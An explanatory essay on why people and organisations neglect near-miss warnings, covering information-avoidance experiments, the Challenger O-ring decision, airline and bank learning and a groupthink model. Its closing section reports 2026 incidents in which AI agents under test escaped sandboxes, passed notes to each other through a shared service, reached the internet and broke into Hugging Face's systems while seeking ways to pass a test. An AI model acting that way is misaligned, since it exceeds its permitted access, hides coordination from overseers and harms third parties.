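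| Participants | Milder prospect | Declined the result | Harsher prospect | Declined the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 women | Test by cheek swab | 45% | Test by cervical examination | 66% |
| 82 women | Cheek swab, no mention of treatment | 43% | Cheek swab, then pills for an unspecified period | 67% |
| 66 men and women | Pills for two weeks | 21% | Pills for life | 52% |

The prospect of a harsher remedy raised avoidance by 21 to 31 points in three experiments that varied it in different ways. The samples were small groups of students, but the results are unlikely to be a fluke because all three experiments agreed.

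The prospect of a harsher remedy made students less willing to find out whether they were in danger, but they were no less worried about the disease and thought it just as serious. The researchers didn't ask how likely the students thought they were to have the deficiency, which is the belief a reluctant patient would find most convenient to change.

Some of this avoidance was sensible. A student who had already decided never to take a daily pill for life had nothing to gain from a high-risk result, and would have had to take a test if she got one. An inspector's report doesn't normally oblige the homeowner to rewire, but the price of rewiring should still affect how much he wants to know. If there is a 35 percent chance that his house shares the fault, an inspection is worth up to about $540 to him when rewiring costs $5,000 and about $190 when it costs $6,000. Above $6,540, the inspection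 is worth nothing, because he would leave the wiring alone whatever the inspector found. People who avoid information more as the remedy becomes more expensive may be reasoning correctly. A homeowner who turned down a free inspection when rewiring costs $5,000 would be harder to defend.

Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a clear real-world example of people avoiding bad news. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of developing it. A genetic test gives a definite answer and insurance generally covers it, yet only 7 percent of people at high risk choose to find out. *Measuring Information Preferences* (2020) takes this figure from research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), who also found that untested people were optimistic about their health. Untested people made decisions about things like having children and retiring as if they didn't have the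 disease, while people who knew they had it decided differently.

But those people had no remedy to avoid, because doctors could do nothing to prevent the disease. Many of them may have reasonably judged that years of not knowing were worth more to them than better plans. Their optimism makes this look less like a calm judgment, though, because a person who chooses not to take the test should still think his chance of getting the disease is about 50 percent, and plan accordingly.

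People will also pay to avoid bad news when more can be done about it. *Measuring Information Preferences* describes an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) in which participants gave up part of their earnings to avoid learning the result of a test for a sexually transmitted disease. They were more likely to do this when the disease was more severe and the result would therefore matter most.

### Looking harder at bad news

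The homeowner might ask for a second inspection if the first found a fault, but would be unlikely to if it found nothing wrong. Ditto and Lopez showed in 1992 that people apply this double standard. According to Decision Science News, they told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and had them put saliva on a test strip and wait. The strip was ordinary yellow paper that would never change colour. Some participants had been told that a colour change meant they were healthy, so the unchanged strip was bad news. Others had been told that a change meant they had the deficiency, so for them it was good news.

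When the unchanged strip was bad news, participants waited about half a minute longer before accepting that the test was finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. In another experiment, people who received the bad result rated the test as less accurate than people who received the good one did.

Doubting a bad test result more than a good one can be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks that 5 percent of people have the deficiency and that the test is right 90 percent of the time. After a good result, the chance that he is healthy is more than 99 percent. After a bad one, the chance that he is ill is only 32 percent. Even if he doesn't care which result he gets, he should check the bad one and accept the good one, because most positive tests for a rare disease in young people who seem healthy are false alarms. He could also reasonably suspect that the test is faulty, as he would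 suspect a thermometer that showed frost in July.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem. Across five experiments, 1,714 participants tried to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify those patterns correctly. People know from experience that they are usually healthy, but the participants had no such reason to expect the painful patterns to be rare, so wishful thinking is the more natural explanation.

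The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out. Offering more money for accuracy reduced it only when people could see the pattern more clearly by trying harder. Engelmann and colleagues found no corresponding effect when the patterns could lead to a gain, which suggests that the effect was a response to dread rather than a general habit of seeing what one hopes to see.

A friend's account of one bad evening is much more ambiguous than most of these patterns, so the homeowner can easily interpret it the way he wants. Hearing the story again probably won't help him much, but an inspection might, because it would replace some of the ambiguity with a fact about his own walls. However, the experiments varied how unpleasant the danger was, not how expensive it was to avoid, so they don't show whether a higher cost has the same effect.

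### A model of convenient beliefs

Economists have modeled how price could have this effect. Akerlof and Dickens argued in 1982 that workers in hazardous jobs may persuade themselves that the work is safe, because feeling afraid every day is unpleasant, and may then fail to buy safety equipment when it becomes available. Brunnermeier and Parker's more general 2005 model assumes that people hold the beliefs that best balance the comfort of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it causes. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) applies similar reasoning to voters.

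A small version fits the homeowner. Suppose he can either accept his friend's story, which puts his yearly risk at 0.65 percent, or dismiss it and keep his old estimate of 0.40 percent. He then follows the decision rule honestly, given what he believes. Suppose also that the higher figure is correct. Two things burden him over the next five years. One is the cost he really faces, which is either the price of rewiring or an expected fire loss of $6,540. The other is the cost he *expects*, which hangs over him in the meantime, and which we count at half its dollar value:

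total burden = real expected cost + ½ × the cost he expects.

If rewiring costs $5,000, he is better off believing his friend. If he accepts the story, he rewires, and his burden is $5,000 plus half of $5,000, or $7,500. If he dismisses it, he leaves the wiring alone. His expected loss is then $6,540, but he thinks it is only $4,000, so his burden is $6,540 plus half of $4,000, or $8,540.

| Price of rewiring | Burden if he accepts the story | Burden if he dismisses it | The easier belief |
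|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $4,500 (rewires) | $4,500 (rewires) | No difference |
| $5,000 | $7,500 (rewires) | $8,540 (does nothing) | Accept |
| $6,000 | $9,000 (rewires) | $8,540 (does nothing) | Dismiss |
| $8,000 | $9,810 (does nothing) | $8,540 (does nothing) | Dismiss |

Once the price of rewiring passes about $5,690, he finds it easier to think that she exaggerated. Her story is the same, and at $6,000 rewiring would still be worth $540 more than it costs. He dismisses the danger because accepting it would mean dreading the bill as well as paying it. The week of dust and strangers has the same effect if he adds it to the price. A more anxious man would dismiss the story at a lower price, even at $5,000 if the expected cost weighed on him at more than about one and a half times its dollar value.

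If rewiring costs $8,000, he is right not to do it, so his false belief doesn't make that decision worse. It can still make other decisions worse, since he may not bother to install a smoke alarm. If rewiring costs $3,000, he would do it on either estimate and gains nothing by fooling himself.

People don't consciously choose their beliefs this way, and anyone who did would have to know the real risk to decide whether to ignore it. Economists usually mean only that people behave as if they made such a choice. Oster and her colleagues proposed Brunnermeier and Parker's model to explain what they had found about Huntington's disease, and it does account for people who both avoid the test and plan as if they were healthy. But the model was applied to those findings after the fact, so it needs further tests. The most direct one here would be to tell two groups the same near-miss story, quote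 one group a higher price for the remedy, and pay everyone for an accurate estimate of the risk.

### Does frightening people help?

In the model, dread gives people a reason to look away. Many health campaigns assume instead that people who are frightened enough will act. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain when fear leads people to act and when it leads them to look away with the *extended parallel process model*.

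According to Witte, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for instance by calling an electrician. If they think the remedy won't work or that they can't carry it out, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

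A $5,000 bill could therefore affect two homeowners quite differently. One would hate to part with the money, but he has it and knows he can fix the problem, so a frightening story should make him more likely to do so. The other has $300 in the bank. A more vivid story would give him more fear to manage but no way to pay, so in Witte's model he will decide that his friend is always dramatic.

The largest test of these ideas partly supports them. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people, with 27,372 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average recipient ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. As the model predicts, messages that also told people they could do something effective had about twice the effect of those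 that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). But under the model, frightening messages without this reassurance should have failed or backfired, and they still helped a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear made things worse.

Other researchers read the evidence differently. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and that measured behaviour. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when confidence was high, much as Witte would expect. There were few such experiments, so the result is less secure than an average over 127 papers, but the test is more direct. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued that enthusiasm for fear appeals rests on a misreading of the research. Psychologists who study climate messages also disagree about whether combining dire predictions with solutions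 helps, as Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*.

We can't learn much from this research about the effect of a remedy's price. The meta-analyses compare messages that offer an effective remedy with messages that don't, and a remedy can be effective and affordable but still very unwelcome. Howell and Shepperd's students could easily have taken a daily pill, but more than half preferred not to know whether they needed one. So people can avoid finding out whether they need a remedy even when they could easily carry it out.

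### Do 80 percent of people ignore danger?

Some campaigners believe that people normally refuse to accept a danger. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that about 80 percent of people show symptoms of "normalcy bias" during disasters, a tendency to underestimate the possibility of disaster and believe that life will go on as usual. PauseAI applies the term to people who dismiss the risk that AI could wipe out humanity.

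PauseAI doesn't name a study for the figure, so its origin is uncertain. It closely resembles a 1951 estimate by the psychiatrist James Tyhurst, who studied how people reacted to fires and a flood. He reported that about three-quarters of them were stunned and bewildered during the disaster, a smaller share stayed calm and effective, and the rest behaved in ways that made matters worse. The survival psychologist John Leach later gave similar proportions, which writers on emergencies often round to 10, 80 and 10 percent.

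If this is the source, the figure doesn't measure disbelief, because a person who stands dazed in a burning corridor may be convinced that the building is on fire. Tyhurst was describing people in the middle of a disaster, not people who had months to think about a warning, so we can't use his figure to estimate how many homeowners will dismiss a friend's story or how many people will dismiss a warning about AI.

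PauseAI's other evidence is also hard to interpret. Survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 waited an average of six minutes before they began to leave, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. Some of them probably found it hard to believe that anything was seriously wrong, but many were trying to find out what had happened. Some people in the South Tower stayed because they trusted an official announcement, made before the second plane hit, that their building was secure.

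### Motive, prior belief or distrust?

People who reject an unwelcome warning may also have already held different beliefs, or different views about whom to trust. A homeowner who has read that old wiring is usually safe should be harder to convince than one who has read the opposite, regardless of what they think of the price of replacing it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, point out that most research on climate denial can't separate motives from other influences on belief, because researchers can't easily assign people to political parties.

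The researchers could, however, give some people a motive and withhold it from others. They told 1,599 American adults about a $20 donation to fight climate change. About half could cancel the donation and keep the money, and 41 percent of that group did. The others could only divide the $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for an accurate answer. If people adjust their beliefs to excuse their behaviour, those who could keep the money should have guessed higher.

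Participants who could take the money named a slightly lower number, 33.3 against 35.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, any effect in the predicted direction was probably smaller than one scientist in 100. In another part of the study, participants who could take the money were also no more likely to choose a video that played down climate change.

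This is strong evidence against one kind of self-deception, but weaker evidence against solution aversion, because the researchers varied whether people could enrich themselves, not how burdensome a remedy would be. Keeping $20 may make few people feel guilty, and those who kept it had already done so before they were asked the question. But the study was far larger than the experiments that made solution aversion famous, and its participants had a financial reason to give their honest opinion. Campbell and Kay's result would be more convincing if it held up under the same conditions.

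People who avoid information also may not be doing so to protect themselves. Exley and Kessler (2023) reran a well-known type of experiment on information avoidance, adding conditions in which learning the truth couldn't make anyone look bad. With 6,421 participants, they found that concern about one's image did cause some avoidance, but much less than researchers might have expected. A homeowner who never arranges an inspection could be afraid of the result or just busy.

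When a warning comes from someone who would profit from the remedy, it can be reasonable to believe the warning less if the remedy is expensive. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 35 percent chance that his house has a wiring fault, and an electrician who wants the job recommends rewiring. If the electrician recommends it in 90 percent of faulty houses and 60 percent of sound ones, his advice should raise the homeowner's estimate to only 45 percent. If a bigger fee would tempt the electrician to recommend rewiring in 80 percent of sound houses, the same advice should raise the estimate to only 38 percent. A report of a fault from an independent inspector, who finds the fault in 90 percent of faulty houses and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of sound ones, should raise it to 83 percent.

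His friend earns nothing if he rewires, so the price gives him no such reason to doubt her. Suppose he trusted her story before he saw the quote, and an inspector with nothing to sell has found the fault. If he still finds the danger hard to believe, the $5,000 cost is probably why, since distrust is no longer a good explanation.

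## Why do organisations stop treating near misses as warnings?

A housing company might own 400 flats with the same old wiring as the homeowner's. If a socket in one of them smoulders and goes out, the tenant calls the caretaker, who replaces it in ten minutes and moves on to a blocked drain. That solves the tenant's problem, but nobody who could order an inspection of the other 399 flats hears about it.

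Hospital staff often behave like this caretaker. *Fix and forget or fix and report* looked at moments when staff could either fix a problem and move on, or fix it and also report it. They nearly always fixed it without reporting it. Many also had a poor understanding of what a near miss was.

The homeowner hears the warning, decides what to do, pays for the repair and would lose his house in a fire. In an organisation, these things usually fall to different people. If the caretaker does report the socket, it may be to a manager who has promised to finish the year's repairs on schedule. Inspecting 400 flats would certainly delay the manager, while a fire probably wouldn't happen during his time in the job. Even if the inspection prevented a fire, nobody would know that he had been right to order it.

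The company's response also depends on whether its rules require proof of safety or proof of danger. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the wiring is dangerous. On that evidence, the company has to stop letting flats if it needs proof that they are safe, but it carries on if it needs proof that they are dangerous before it stops. Neither rule requires the company to compare the cost of the remedy with the loss it would prevent.

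### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

Schedules, divided information, careers and the burden of proof all contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built from stacked segments. At each joint, a rubber O-ring about a quarter of an inch thick, with a second as a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the disaster to a faulty joint design. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

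Hot gas first eroded a primary O-ring in November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, to a depth of 0.053 inch. The designers had expected no erosion. After more erosion in early 1984, engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inch missing. NASA therefore decided that erosion was no reason to stop flying.

In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past two primary rings. On a flight that April, a primary ring in another joint never sealed, and gas eroded the backup ring. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but the manager of the booster programme waived it for every flight that followed, including the final flight of *Challenger*.

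After each safe return, managers came to see damage that had once surprised them as normal, and they judged any new damage against it. An organisation that accepts anything no worse than what it has already survived can only become more tolerant. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected in particular to the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded them only a third of the way to the depth at which they failed. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so they had no such safety margin, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to know how deep it would go next time.

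The safe flights did provide some evidence about the risk. Suppose NASA had started with the homeowner's rough guess that one dangerous event in five becomes a disaster. Seven of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last had damaged O-rings in the joints between segments, and none ended in disaster, which would lower the guess from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Since 29 percent of flights had this damage, the risk from these joints would be about 2.4 percent per flight, or one disaster in 41 flights. The starting guess is arbitrary, but seven lucky flights could not have justified the estimate NASA managers gave Feynman, which was about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle.

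Those flights also said little about a launch in freezing weather, because no joint had ever been colder than 53°F.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that the O-rings might fail in the cold. The company recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

NASA's propulsion experts attacked the engineers' data, which NASA officials later said "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The experts had some grounds. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, hot gas had also blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold.

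But the engineers had based their case only on flights with damage. With all 24 flights included, the pattern is much clearer. All four with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Unlike the homes without trouble in the homeowner's case, which weakened the warning, the flights without damage would have strengthened it, because they had all taken place in warmer weather.

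Thiokol's engineers had persuaded Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to oppose the launch. The company's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. The Online Ethics Center says he changed his vote under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. The engineers still objected.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had shifted. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. The paper attributes this to pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. The engineers had good reason to worry but no proof that the joint would fail, so the shift alone could have decided the argument against them.

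The objection also never reached the people who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission found that they did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice, or its engineers' continued opposition to the launch. The Commission thought they would very probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran NASA's propulsion centre, testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them.

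NASA had postponed this launch earlier that day because of a stuck hatch handle and strong crosswinds. But its launch rules set a limit for crosswinds and none for the temperature of the joints, so the engineers were asking for a new rule the night before the launch.

### Drift or a deliberate gamble?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern *normalization of deviance*, meaning that an organisation comes to accept a departure from its safety standards because no disaster has followed.

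Vaughan contrasted it with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers knowingly break safety rules because they expect to gain. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers, and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. The Commission judged them more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall centre, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

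Under the decision rule, these are different mistakes. A landlord who correctly estimates the chance of a fire but keeps the old wiring because the tenants would bear most of the loss is counting only his own costs. A landlord who has drifted underestimates the danger. Making the first landlord pay for any fire should change his decision, but it may have little effect on the second, who doesn't expect one.

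It's often hard to tell which has happened, because people under pressure to keep a schedule may come to believe whatever lets them keep it. Similarly, the homeowner sincerely finds his friend's story less convincing after seeing the price of rewiring.

Drift can happen without a large bureaucracy. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a Southwest Airlines flight that landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after a steep, fast approach called a "slam dunk". The approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the plane crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

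An organisation can also rely on someone else's safe experience. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say that Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by telling regulators that it had performed well in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, which Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Boeing's mistake is like a homeowner assuming their wiring is safe because a neighbour's is, without checking that both are the same kind.

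### The organisations nobody investigates

Investigators found drift at NASA because seven people had died and a presidential commission could demand the records. Investigators seldom look this closely at an organisation that drifts for 20 years without an accident, or at one that notices a problem and quietly corrects it.

Suppose 100 organisations have each found a flaw in something they operate, and five later have a disaster. Investigators study those five and find drift in all of them. If none of the other 95 had drifted, drift would be a nearly perfect warning of disaster. If 60 of them had, only 5 of the 65 drifting organisations, or about 8 percent, would have had a disaster. Investigators can't find out which is true by studying the five disasters more closely.

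Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. This suggests that drift is common, but the more common it is, the less it helps predict which organisations will have a disaster.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. An investigator who knows what happened can easily pick out the one memo that mattered among thousands, and outcome bias may distort his judgment of the people who ignored it.

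*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that managers who learn from successful companies form false beliefs about what works because they see mainly the companies that survived. A risky policy can look like the reason for success if the companies it ruined have disappeared.

Following many organisations over time, including those that never had a disaster, is a better way to find out whether they learn from near misses.

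### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyses data on 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical method compares each airline with itself at different times, so lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes or size, can't explain the results.

Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses without one. Madsen told Newswise that airlines pay attention to the kinds of events known to have caused accidents, such as fires on board or ice on the wings, but neglect others, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should be stationary.

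This resembles what happened at NASA, which postponed a launch because of crosswinds but not because of cold joints. It also matches the earlier experiments, in which a near miss alarmed people only when they saw how close it had come to disaster. Dillon and Tinsley worked on both the experiments and the airline study, so the findings are not fully independent, but the airline data come from a real industry.

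A more innocent explanation for part of the result is that near misses that have never led to an accident may be less dangerous. If rolling planes were never likely to hit anything, an airline could investigate every case and fix the cause, and its accident record would hardly change. A finding that safety didn't improve therefore doesn't prove that nobody paid attention.

Airlines may also look safer after an accident merely because more ordinary periods tend to follow unusually bad ones. But this can't easily explain why airlines improved after other airlines' accidents.

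Even detailed records can leave it unclear whether a near miss is good or bad news. According to Georgetown University, a month of surveillance at four airports recorded how often two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, and none of them collided.

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
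| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had by far the most close calls, and according to the university's account they were 31 percent more frequent there than at Minneapolis. But relative to the number of interactions, they were about 11 percent less frequent. Memphis had the highest rate, though it is very uncertain because it is based on only five events. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's close calls mean that it is more likely to have a collision or that its staff are better at handling planes close together. In the two-step model, the counts help to estimate how often dangerous events happen, but a month without collisions is little evidence of how often those events become disasters.

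Airlines still handle near misses much better than *Challenger* alone would suggest. Many employ investigators whose main work is reviewing minor incidents and near misses, according to *The invisible work of risk management* in Risk and Regulation. Madsen himself said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

### Do banks learn from each other's narrow escapes?

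A bank that hears another bank almost failed is in much the same position as the homeowner who hears about his friend's socket. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) studied whether American banks became more likely to survive after failures and near-failures among other banks or among thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans).

Near-failures at other banks helped banks survive more than failures did. For thrifts, failures and near-failures had about the same value. Banks learned more from trouble at nearby institutions than from trouble far away, as one would expect if warnings are more useful when they come from similar institutions.

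Organisations can learn a lot from a reported near miss, possibly because competitors of a bank that nearly failed can see how it recovered. After a collapse, they may learn what went wrong but not what would have fixed it.

Organisations may benefit from trouble at others nearby partly because they gain customers. When a local bank closes, its rivals can take over its customers, which helps them survive even if their managers learn nothing. But this should make failures more helpful than near-failures, and Kim and Miner found that near-failures helped banks more.

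A near-failure in banking is also harder to dismiss than a scorched socket, because it usually involves heavy losses and worried depositors, which make it look like a disaster that almost happened. The finding therefore fits with the airline study, in which companies learned from near misses when the danger was obvious.

Banks don't always benefit from their own narrow escapes. In *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, Kim, Kim and Miner (2009) studied American banks founded between 1984 and 1998. A bank's own successes and recoveries improved its chance of survival only after it had accumulated enough of them. The researchers had predicted that a little experience could do harm, because managers may draw the wrong lesson from one or two cases. For example, a bank may credit its strategy for a recovery that was caused by rising house prices.

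Familiarity can also make organisations less attentive to warnings. Mitsuhashi (2012) found that Japanese companies operating nuclear power plants learned less from an event elsewhere if it was almost identical to one they had already encountered. Some loss of interest is reasonable, since another example of a well-understood hazard teaches a company little. But Mitsuhashi offers this reduced learning as a reason why companies repeat others' mistakes, which suggests that some stopped paying attention before they had dealt with the hazard. Airlines, by contrast, learned best from familiar types of near miss. Perhaps recognising a danger helps people take an event seriously, but having seen the same event before makes them think they have nothing left to learn.

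### When does denial spread?

In the explanations so far, people in organisations failed to act on warnings because they didn't hear them, didn't recognise the danger or had reasons to keep going. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models an organisation in which everyone sees the same bad news, and whether each person faces it depends on whether the others do.

When members of a group work on a joint project, each can accept bad news and stop, or dismiss it and carry on. Dismissing it spares them dread, as it did for the homeowner facing a large bill, and keeps their hopes up. But they then waste effort on a project they should have abandoned.

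Let *H* be the value of one person's work if the news is good, and *L* its value if the news is bad. Each worker receives a share *α* of the value of his own work, and the others receive the remaining 1 − *α*.

If *L* is negative, a colleague who carries on after bad news makes everyone worse off. The truth is then more painful to face because it includes the damage he is about to do, so denial spreads. If *L* is positive, his mistaken enthusiasm still benefits the others. This makes the truth less painful than it would have been without him, so they have less reason to avoid it.

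For some groups, both honesty and denial can sustain themselves. If *p* is the probability of good news, this is possible when

(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*).

The right side is the harm that other people's denial does to someone who faces the facts. The left side is small when bad news is rare, because people who habitually dismiss it can still feel fairly sure that all is well. People must also care moderately about hope and dread, because everyone faces the facts if they care too little and nobody does if they care too much.

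Suppose Ann and Ben are business partners, and each can put another $2,000 of work into a product. Each partner's work will earn $10,000 if the product is sound and lose $10,000 if it is flawed. They split gains and losses equally, so *α* is one half. There was a 90 percent chance of good news, but the news is bad. Each dollar they expect to gain or lose gives them 60 cents' worth of hope or dread beforehand.

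| | Ann faces the news | Ann dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben faces the news | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Ben dismisses it | −$8,000 | −$7,200 |

The table gives Ann's total, including her feelings. If Ben stops work, she does best to stop too. Dismissing the news would give her $6,000 worth of hope, but she would spend $2,000 on work and lose $5,000 as her half of the damage.

If Ben carries on, facing the news costs her $5,000 for her half of the damage he does, plus $3,000 worth of dread. Dismissing it costs $2,000 in work and $10,000 in losses, but gives her $4,800 worth of hope. She gets less hope than before because she knows she would have dismissed any bad news, so she can be only 90 percent confident. She is still $800 better off dismissing the news as he does.

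Ben is in the same position, so they may both face the facts and lose nothing, or both dismiss them and end up $7,200 worse off. The condition holds because 0.1 × $20,000 is $2,000, which is less than half of $10,000. Denial would no longer sustain itself at 50 cents of hope or dread per dollar, and honesty would no longer sustain itself at 75 cents.

Now suppose that each person's work would still earn $2,000 if the product were flawed. With feelings this strong, Ann would dismiss the news whatever Ben did, but his denial would make hers slightly less attractive. She would gain $4,460 by dismissing the news if he faced it and $3,920 if he dismissed it too.

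The model predicts that harmful denial will spread most readily in close groups whose members share a common fate and can't easily leave. It also predicts that people will copy the denial of those whose mistakes could hurt them most. A worker who could lose her job because of her boss's false optimism has a strong reason to share it. The boss has less reason to copy the worker, whose mistakes pose little threat to the boss.

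### What evidence supports the model?

Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how they ranked for intelligence and adjusted their beliefs too little when the news was bad. The bias disappeared when researchers assigned ranks at random, so people seem to resist bad news when it is about themselves. The experiments support the model's assumption about individuals but don't test whether denial spreads.

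The financial crisis of 2008 provides evidence from real companies. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, which bundles home loads into investments, were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. People who knew that the market was about to collapse would be unlikely to put their own savings into it, so this counts against the theory that the managers were knowingly taking risks with other people's money. But optimists may have been more likely to enter the business, and each manager could have deceived himself without being influenced by colleagues.

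Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market. A direct test would give pairs of people the same bad news and vary whether one partner's mistake costs or earns the other money. Denial should spread in the first case and weaken in the second.

*Challenger* only partly fits the model. The officials who made the final decision couldn't have been in denial about the engineers' objections, because nobody had told them. Once Thiokol's managers had approved the launch, its engineers had good reason to dread it and no power to stop it. The model predicts that people in that position will tend to adopt their managers' optimism, but the engineers still believed that the O-rings could fail.

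## How have AI companies and governments responded to near misses with AI systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by writing code and using other software. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. Anthropic, a major rival of OpenAI, then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. In September, an OpenAI agent again escaped from a restricted environment.

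Both companies stopped some of their work for a few weeks. The White House organised a voluntary agreement, while California took OpenAI to court.

### When is a break-in a near miss?

The attack harmed Hugging Face. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories. The attack was a near miss only compared with something worse, so anyone who calls it a near miss should say what the worse event would have been.

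In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, or network of hijacked computers (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But he was forecasting what future models could do, and the July agents may never have been close to it. A smaller disaster was more plausible, because the July agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and could presumably have deleted or leaked much more than they did.

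Nothing worse happened partly because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and partly because of luck. The agents were mostly looking for ways to pass a test and sought little else on the company's servers, but nobody had designed that aim as a safeguard.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a more formal way to classify such events in its *Q&A* (2026), with five levels of severity for loss of control over AI. At Level 3, people can still reverse what is happening, while at Level 4 they may be losing that ability. OpenAI stopped its agents in July and locked away the main model, which points to Level 3. But the institute lists real harm as a possible sign of Level 4, and Hugging Face had suffered some.

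A former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency wrote in the Oman Observer that none of the summer's incidents had led to "consequential harm" (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, 2026). That is fair if she means harm on the scale of a power cut or a poisoned water supply, though Hugging Face may disagree.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments, and many were not allowed to use the internet. During a training run on 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared software service. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month.

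On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate, or how much that mattered. OpenAI resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

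OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company worked out the next day that its agents were responsible. It told the public on 21 July, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

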